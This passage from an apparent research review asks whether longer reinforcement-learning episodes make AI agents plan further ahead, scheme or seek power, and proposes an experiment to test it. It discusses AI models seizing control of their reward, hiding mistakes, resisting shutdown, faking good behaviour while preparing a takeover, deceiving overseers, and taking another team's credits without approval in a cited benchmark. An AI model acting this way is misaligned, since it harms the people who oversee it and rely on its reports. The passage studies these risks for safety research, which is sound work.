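A model that cares only about the reward for its episode could still have a reason to act after the episode ends, depending on what it takes that reward to be. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants the number recorded for its episode never to be edited. Even if the episode lasted only an hour, the model would have a reason to protect the record indefinitely, and to keep the power to do so. He therefore advises caution about changing the rewards for an episode after it has ended.

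Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying look the same in training, so he expects an AI to learn to avoid getting caught. A commenter, apparently Shah, replied that rewards depend on actions within some bounded time $T$, so an AI should seek power only if doing so increases its reward within $T$. Another commenter expected $T$ to grow to a year or even ten years, because many valuable tasks need long-term memory.

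Byrnes answered that no such $T$ limits how far ahead people plan, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a learner's goals can't extend beyond its experience of reward. But Byrnes was mainly defending his view about a hypothetical kind of AI that learns more like a brain, and he says his claims about language models trained with automatically checked rewards were weaker. The example also doesn't show that long-term goals come from reward, since a child hears about careers from other people long before having one.

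### Long-term goals from pretraining

Language models also learn about long-term goals from the text they are trained to predict, which is full of people who save for retirement, raise children or plant forests for later generations. To predict such text well, a model has to represent goals that last for decades, so reinforcement learning starts from a model that already represents them. Limiting episodes to one month therefore doesn't restrict which goals the model can represent or might take up.

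Some of these goals are harmful. Shah wants to filter certain material about AI alignment out of the pretraining data, partly because it could teach the model the persona of a malicious AI, which poor later training or a badly chosen prompt might then bring out. He also thinks that many current examples of scheming look like a model playing an incompetent villain from science fiction.

Still, a model that can write convincingly about a dictator doesn't necessarily seek power. Most long-term human goals are modest and leave other people in control of their own lives. Pretraining is thus a strong reason not to infer short-term goals from short episodes, but a weak reason to expect ambitious and harmful goals. The goals a model acts on depend on the rest of its training and on its prompt.

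### Agents built to plan for the long term

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that pursues rewards far into the future and receives a large reward when people are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can prove this wrong. The paper argues that the agent then has an incentive to take control of the reward.

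In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues extend the concern to long-term planning agents in general, including those not trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains in its summary, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), that a test of whether a system would escape control may have to give it an opportunity to escape. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

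This argument is about agents that already plan for the long term. It applies to a model trained on month-long episodes only if that model also pursues outcomes beyond the month. The best reply is that the ability to plan far ahead doesn't imply having goals for the distant future. A model might write an excellent ten-year plan for a railway because a user asked for one, without having any goal of getting the railway built.

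However, developers may remove this distinction themselves. If a company tells an agent to run a business for the next ten years, the prompt gives it a long-term goal, however short its training episodes were. Carlsmith likewise expects that agents given goals by users could sometimes behave like schemers. Shah's argument is about goals a model learns from reward, so it offers little reassurance about goals that users assign.

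### Harm before the episode ends

A goal that ends with the episode can still motivate serious harm. An agent that cares only about this week's score may hide its mistakes, take access nobody gave it, or resist a shutdown that would make it lose the reward. For example, the goal of doing well on the test is enough to explain the Hugging Face intrusion.

The episode's length determines which of these acts could earn reward. In Carlsmith's example, seizing control of its reward process would take any AI at least six months. A model that wants only reward within a shorter episode has no reason to help prepare for this. It might report other AIs' preparations if that earned reward in time. If seizing control took three weeks, a model trained on month-long episodes would have a reason to try. It could also pretend to be well behaved for most of the month, much as a schemer would.

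Short-term goals make a model easier to test. If a model pursues only reward within the episode, a tester can offer reward for bad behaviour and see whether the model misbehaves. A scheming model, whose goals extend beyond the episode, may refuse and wait for a better opportunity. Short-term goals therefore reduce some dangers, especially long preparation for a takeover, but this protection weakens as episodes get longer.

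### How to test where a goal ends

To find out where a goal ends, a tester has to make the agent give up something during the episode for a benefit after it. Carlsmith suggests a choice of this kind for an agent trained to collect gold coins. Suppose the agent can keep 10 coins, or invest 4 of them and receive another 20 later. The tester varies when the 20 coins arrive:

| Arrival of the 20 coins | Goal ends with the episode | Goal has no end | Habit of investing |
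|---|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | Invests | Invests | Invests |
| After scoring | Keeps 10 | Invests | Invests |
| Never, and the agent knows it | Keeps 10 | Keeps 10 | Invests |

The second row separates a bounded goal from an unbounded one, and the third identifies an agent that invests out of habit. A language model might also invest because it thinks the user wants coins later, so the prompt in another version should state that only coins held at scoring count. Pausing the episode for a day before the coins arrive would help show whether the agent's limit is in steps or calendar time.

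If an agent disobeyed its instructions and gave up reward for coins it would never be scored on, that would be good evidence that its goal extends beyond the episode. Keeping its 10 coins would be weaker evidence of a bounded goal, because a schemer that suspected a test might do the same. Carlsmith therefore recommends studying how far goals extend in models that don't yet have situational awareness.

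He also reports a related experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) with very simple agents. Each day counted as an episode, and the agent could either take a reward of 1 or give the next day's agent a reward of 10. Always giving yields an average of nearly 10 a day and always taking yields 1, but on any single day the agent gets more reward by taking.

Agents trained with a basic policy gradient learned to take the reward of 1 rather than give. GRPO should favour the same choice if all attempts in a group start on the same day. If the previous agent gave, every attempt inherits 10, so those that give score 10 and those that take score 11. With half of each in the group, the average is 10.5, so giving gets a negative advantage. The inherited 10 cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group average.

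Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes produced agents that gave, although the researchers had set it to ignore future episodes. Of the five agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three learned to take and two gave almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives also usually receives, so its estimate of the value of giving can include the reward produced by giving the day before. A method that trained a population of agents and selected among them also favoured giving.

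Developers therefore can't assume that training ignores everything beyond what they define as an episode. The result for policy gradients is mildly reassuring for language models, which are mostly trained with such methods. But the experiment only tested which action training reinforces when the agent faces the same choice every day, so we don't know whether an agent that never faced such a choice in training would take the next day into account when it could first affect it.

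## Separating the effect of horizon from other causes

Suppose a developer switches a coding agent's training from ten-minute repairs to three-hour projects. The new agent retries more often after failures, keeps notes and writes its own tests. The longer episodes may have caused this, but the projects are also harder, each attempt gives the agent more text to learn from, and the developer has probably added tools and spent more on computing. Any of these alone could have changed the agent's behaviour.

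### What changes along with episode length

| What changes | How it could make an agent look more agentic by itself |
|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Harder tasks cause more errors, so even an unchanged agent has more occasions to retry |
| Training compute | More updates make the agent more skilled, and a skilled agent has more options left after a failure |
| Number of tokens | Long episodes contain more repairs and checks for training to reinforce |
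| Tools | An agent with a file system can keep notes, and one with a search engine can look things up |
| Reward | A bonus for tool calls teaches the agent to keep acting, however long the episode is |
| Context window | An agent that can still see an earlier failure is less likely to repeat it |
| Harness | Reminders, automatic retries and compulsory task lists add plans and persistence from outside the model |
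| Base model | A newer model may have seen more records of agents at work before reinforcement learning began |

An obstacle can change a model's behaviour a great deal without any change in training. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks at a computer terminal, all with the same harness. In one task, the agent had to deal with a cloud service's budget shortfall. It could scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Agents took shortcuts of this kind in 4 of 210 baseline runs, and in 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

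An agent trained over long horizons could show more determined behaviour because its test tasks are longer and contain more obstacles, even if the training had no effect.

Episode length is hard to separate from the amount of training data. Shen and colleagues note that a low step limit leaves the agent with fewer successes and shorter trajectories to learn from. In *DigiRL* (2024), an early study of agents that operate devices, agents learned faster with a limit of 20 steps than with 10, although 10 steps were enough for most of the tasks. *DigiRL* attributes this to the agent having more chances to try in a longer episode. This benefit doesn't involve foresight.

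When tasks differ in length, researchers can't match two training runs on both the number of tasks and the number of actions. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) points out that 800 example actions make up 200 tasks of 4 steps but only 50 tasks of 16 steps. The run with 16-step tasks therefore has less variety if the number of actions is matched, and four times as many actions if the number of tasks is matched.

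Some methods for long episodes also change the reward. The agents in *LexiHorizon* (2026) answer questions by searching, and if the context is small, a run can end before the agent answers and earns any reward. The method therefore enlarges the context, but it also adds a limited bonus for tool calls in runs whose answer earned some reward. If an agent trained this way searches for longer, the reason may be the bonus rather than the larger context.

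The harness can also produce behaviour that doesn't come from any model. In their study of dependable agents, Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system. In 26 of those runs, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that none of the agents had written. Someone reading only the outcome would conclude that an agent had guessed instead of continuing to work.

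### Why the length of a run is a poor measure

Suppose two agents each attempt the same task 100 times and succeed 60 times, taking about 12 steps per success. When the first agent gets stuck, it repeats itself until it reaches the 80-step limit, while the second gives up at step 8. The first agent averages 39 steps per run and the second 10, although they succeed equally often at the same task. All of the first agent's long runs are failures, so someone who sorted its runs by length might wrongly conclude that the long runs came from harder tasks.

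To avoid this bias, *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) measured task length instead of run length. The benchmark tests AI assistants that see through a person's smart glasses and guide the person by voice. A second model plays the person in a simulator. One task is to help a new laboratory worker put away 14 chemical bottles and clear up broken glass.

The researchers counted the actions $B_t$ in the best available reference solution for each task $t$. They then rescaled this number within each of six families of tasks:

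$$h_t = \frac{B_t - B_{\min}}{B_{\max} - B_{\min}}$$

If the shortest task in a family takes 4 actions and the longest 24, a task of 14 actions has a length of 0.5. Repeated or pointless actions by the model don't affect this number.

Across eight models and 120 tasks, the success rate fell by 43.1 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 58.1). It fell with task length in all six task families and in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and family. The number of actions a model took, even in successful runs, would have been a poor measure of task length. On the tasks it completed, Claude Fable 5.1 took 6.75 times the reference number of actions when guiding blind users, but only 1.2 times when warning people of mistakes.

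The researchers say this association doesn't prove that length causes failure, because longer tasks may also need more searching, involve more objects or have stricter safety rules. They call the result provisional, partly because they reconstructed some labels from saved records. The rescaling also means that the 43 points don't correspond to a fixed number of extra actions, since the longest task in one family may be much longer than the longest in another.

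The study also compares the live tasks with versions that keep the same scenes and goals but remove the interaction. Each of these versions asks a single question about recorded images, such as what the full plan should be. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 65% of the planning questions correctly but completed only 25% of the live planning tasks. Carrying out a task over many turns is evidently harder than describing how to do it, but the live version also requires the model to get more things right.

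*UltraHorizon* (2025) varied length within one environment, where agents experiment with symbols on a grid to work out what each one does. The average score fell from 34.4 with one symbol to 5.62 with five. The paper attributes the fall mainly to length, because each symbol's rule is no harder to find. However, with five symbols the agent also has more to remember and more ways to confuse one effect with another, so the difficulty changes too.

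Reference lengths also help identify which tasks a training method improves. *SERO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, raised success in familiar household settings by 8.3 points on tasks with expert plans of up to five steps, but by only 0.1 points on those with seven or more. In unfamiliar settings, the gains were 6.2 and 3.8 points. A higher average success rate therefore doesn't show that an agent has become better at long tasks in particular.

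The three comparisons of task length used finished models, so they show only how success varies with the length of the test. SERO changed the training method, so its results do not show the effect of long training episodes either.

### Comparing models with different training

He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, consists of the 76 scenarios that Alparslan and colleagues later used to test OLMo-3.

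In some scenarios, the prompt comes close to requesting the behaviour being tested. In one, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked for its planned actions, including steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that lists subtle steps may just be answering the question. In another, the model is told that its boss cares only about results and may replace it if a project fails. The benchmark also scores only a model's written answers, not its actions.

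Finished models trained with reinforcement learning usually also differ from those trained without it in size, data and safety training. A higher rate of persistent goal pursuit among the reinforcement-trained models would therefore not show that reinforcement learning caused it, and would be even weaker evidence about the effect of episode length.

Alparslan and colleagues removed many of these differences by testing successive versions of one model, but the apparent effect of reinforcement learning still depends heavily on which versions are compared. Someone who compared only the version after imitation training with the one at step 200 would credit reinforcement learning with a rise of 21 points, although 13 of them came from the earlier training on preferred answers. Comparing the imitation-trained version with the final one would instead suggest that reinforcement learning had lowered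 the rate by 13 points.

The decline also appeared in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, where the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation training to 22.4% in the final version. The wording of the scenarios doesn't seem to explain the decline. Differences such as harmful language or presenting people as obstacles accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, and statistically correcting for harmful wording left the decline unchanged.

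Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers to maths or coding problems gives a model little reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. If so, the decline may not carry over to long tasks in which resources help earn the reward.

The prompt can also matter far more than the type of training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model showed instrumental behaviour in 72% of its responses when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in 4% when the addition discouraged it. A version of the model optimised for longer reasoning showed it in 10% with the discouraging addition. Researchers who gave the two versions different prompts could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

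### Measuring goal-directedness relative to capability

A more capable agent can look more determined simply because its efforts succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

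$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's actual score, $R_0$ is the score from choosing at random, and $R_c^*$ is the score the agent would get if it fully used its capabilities. A value of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its capabilities allow.

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, but the agent doesn't know their heights. It can measure each block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time, so repeated measurements give a better estimate. The researchers first tested how accurately the agent could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then used a simulation to determine the tower that an agent with this accuracy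 should be able to build.

Suppose a tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 cm tall on average, and the agent could reach 17 cm with the measuring accuracy it showed before. If it reaches 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. An agent that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its accuracy allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and context length didn't explain the drop in accuracy. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them.

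Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. The models ranked in much the same order on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether an agent would rebuild a tower after it fell. A prompt urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what it could have achieved.

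These findings are some evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model and differs from capability. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the measure assumes that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. A model might also score low because it was trained to finish quickly. The researchers didn't compare training methods, and they left out thinking models, which often invented the environment's responses. The effects of reinforcement learning matter most for these models.

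The ratio can also rise because the agent has become less capable. Suppose that after training on long episodes, the agent still builds a 16 cm tower but is worse at measuring single blocks, so that full use of its ability would now give only 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness then rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A similar decline is plausible, since Zhu and colleagues found that the quality of single programs fell while success over whole runs rose. A study of training horizon should therefore report the agent's capability along with the ratio.

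### How strong each kind of evidence is

The grades below concern only whether a longer training horizon itself makes agents plan more, persist longer, gather resources or use them more carefully. Evidence that is weak on this question can still be important for safety.

| Evidence | What it holds fixed | What else differs | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied caps on turns | Base model, tasks and reward | Tokens, number of successes and often the order of training | Moderate, but mostly about success rates |
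| Varied optimisation horizon | Base model, environment and maximum episode length | Sometimes an added approval reward | Strong for reward hacking in small environments, untested in long episodes |
| Varied supervision length | Base model and collection of demonstrations | Tokens, compute and which endings the model sees | Moderate for imitation, no direct evidence about reward |
| Comparison of model generations | Sometimes the tasks and the harness | Base model, data, compute, reward and probably episode length | Weak |
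| Incidents | Almost nothing | Anything that changed between models, and which cases become public | Very weak about causes, strong evidence that the behaviour can occur |

Varying the cap comes closest to changing the training horizon alone, but its effect depends on the tasks. In the Elastic Horizon experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a fixed cap of 50 turns helped on AppWorld but made training unstable on BFCL. Shen and colleagues found that a higher cap helped on a complex content-management site but made little difference on a forum. A longer horizon is therefore unlikely to have one general effect. Zhang similarly writes in the survey of credit assignment that the noise in training updates doesn't grow with the horizon by any universal factor.

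MONA has the clearest comparison because it changed which rewards counted, but its language-model episodes had only two steps. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, the study of supervision length, measured persistence directly but used imitation learning. OpenAI's report describes the behaviour in a real long-running model but does not isolate its cause.

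### A proposed experiment

No published experiment appears to have combined the controls needed to separate the effect of horizon from other causes. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The experiment starts from one open model that can already operate a computer, and trains four versions of it:

| | Independent jobs | Dependent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | 4 jobs, each on a fresh computer | 4 jobs on one computer |
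| Long episodes | 32 jobs, each on a fresh computer | 32 jobs on one computer |

Each job is a small piece of office work, such as converting a file or finding a customer's record, and needs about five actions. A short episode therefore takes about 20 actions and a long one about 160. *R-Horizon* (2025) similarly builds long reasoning tasks by joining single problems.

The dependent versions carry files, scripts and unused steps over from one job to the next. In the independent versions, each job has its own step limit and leaves nothing on the computer. The prompt describes every tool in full, so that what the agent learns in one job gives it little advantage in the next.

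All versions use the same tools, harness and context window. The reward is the share of jobs the agent completes correctly, given only at the end of the episode. An all-or-nothing reward would make the long episodes much harder, because the agent would have to get all 32 jobs right.

Linked jobs can still be harder than separate ones, because an early mistake can spoil later work. Motwani and colleagues found this with their chained maths problems. The researchers should therefore run the untrained model first and choose the jobs so that it starts with a similar score in all four versions.

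Long episodes also accustom a model to long histories. To control for this, each short episode begins with a record of up to 28 finished, unrelated jobs. The model then sees similar amounts of text in all versions, but in the short ones its reward depends only on the last four jobs.

Every version receives the same number of updates, and each update uses the same number of generated tokens. One batch might contain 1,024 short episodes or 128 long ones, with 4,096 jobs in either case. The long versions still get only an eighth as many scores. The long independent version helps measure the effect of having fewer scores, because it gets as few as the long dependent version but has almost nothing to gain from looking ahead.

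A useful fifth version would have long, dependent episodes in which each action gets credit only for its own job. If this version behaved like the short ones, the effect would come from how far ahead rewards count rather than the number of actions per episode.

After training, every version attempts the same unseen tasks in a different field, such as running a small website. The tests should include short, medium and long tasks, because a model trained on tasks of one length may do better on tests of that length. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, a model trained by imitation on 4-step tasks completed them perfectly but succeeded on only 25% of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks.

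To measure persistence, the researchers would mix temporary failures with obstacles that require outside help, as in *Knowing When to Stop*, and check whether the agent responds differently to the two. To measure thrift, they would state different budgets and count the tasks the agent completes within each.

A proposed test for subgoals would give the agent 40 steps for the file-conversion task, with a script that takes either 10 or 30 steps to write. An agent that looks ahead should write the script only if writing it takes 10 steps.

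To test for resource-gathering, they would adapt Carlsmith's coin test. The agent could take extra computing credits, which would help with the current task, help only after scoring, or never help. The prompt would say which applies and permit taking them. In a similar control by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless than when it helped.

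| Hypothesis | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Longer episodes are enough | Both long versions show more of the trait than both short ones |
| Long episodes matter only when jobs depend on each other | Only the long dependent version changes clearly |
| Dependence is enough | Both dependent versions change by similar amounts |
| More training of any kind is enough | All four versions change by similar amounts |
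| Training teaches a habit | The long dependent version writes scripts even when they take 30 steps |
| Training teaches a general tendency to gather resources | The long dependent version takes more credits than the others even when they never help |
| Training teaches a goal that reaches past the episode | The long dependent version takes credits that help only after scoring, but not credits that never help |

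The effect of long episodes can differ between traits. For example, they might improve persistence whether or not jobs depend on each other, but teach the pursuit of subgoals only when jobs are dependent. The theory of investment predicts the second pattern for the pursuit of both subgoals and useful resources, because preparation earns more reward only if something carries over to later jobs and enough work remains.

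To test that prediction, the researchers would calculate how much more the longer episodes matter when jobs are dependent:

$$I = (L_{\text{dep}} - S_{\text{dep}}) - (L_{\text{ind}} - S_{\text{ind}})$$

$L$ and $S$ are the average results for long and short episodes. Suppose the agent writes the worthwhile script in 40% of runs of the long dependent version, 15% of the short dependent one, 12% of the long independent one and 10% of the short independent one. Then $I$ is (40 − 15) − (12 − 10) = 23 percentage points.

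Training runs with different random seeds can give quite different results, so each version needs several runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$, the standard error of $I$ with $n$ seeds per version is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 5 points and three seeds per version, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points. With eight seeds, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points. Using eight seeds for all five versions would take 40 training runs.

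If the experiment found no difference, training horizon could still have an effect smaller than 10 points, or one that appears only in episodes with thousands of actions. Adding versions with 64 and 128 jobs would show whether a trait grows steadily with episode length or levels off once episodes are long enough for preparation to be useful. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would test whether the result depends on what the first model learned in pretraining.
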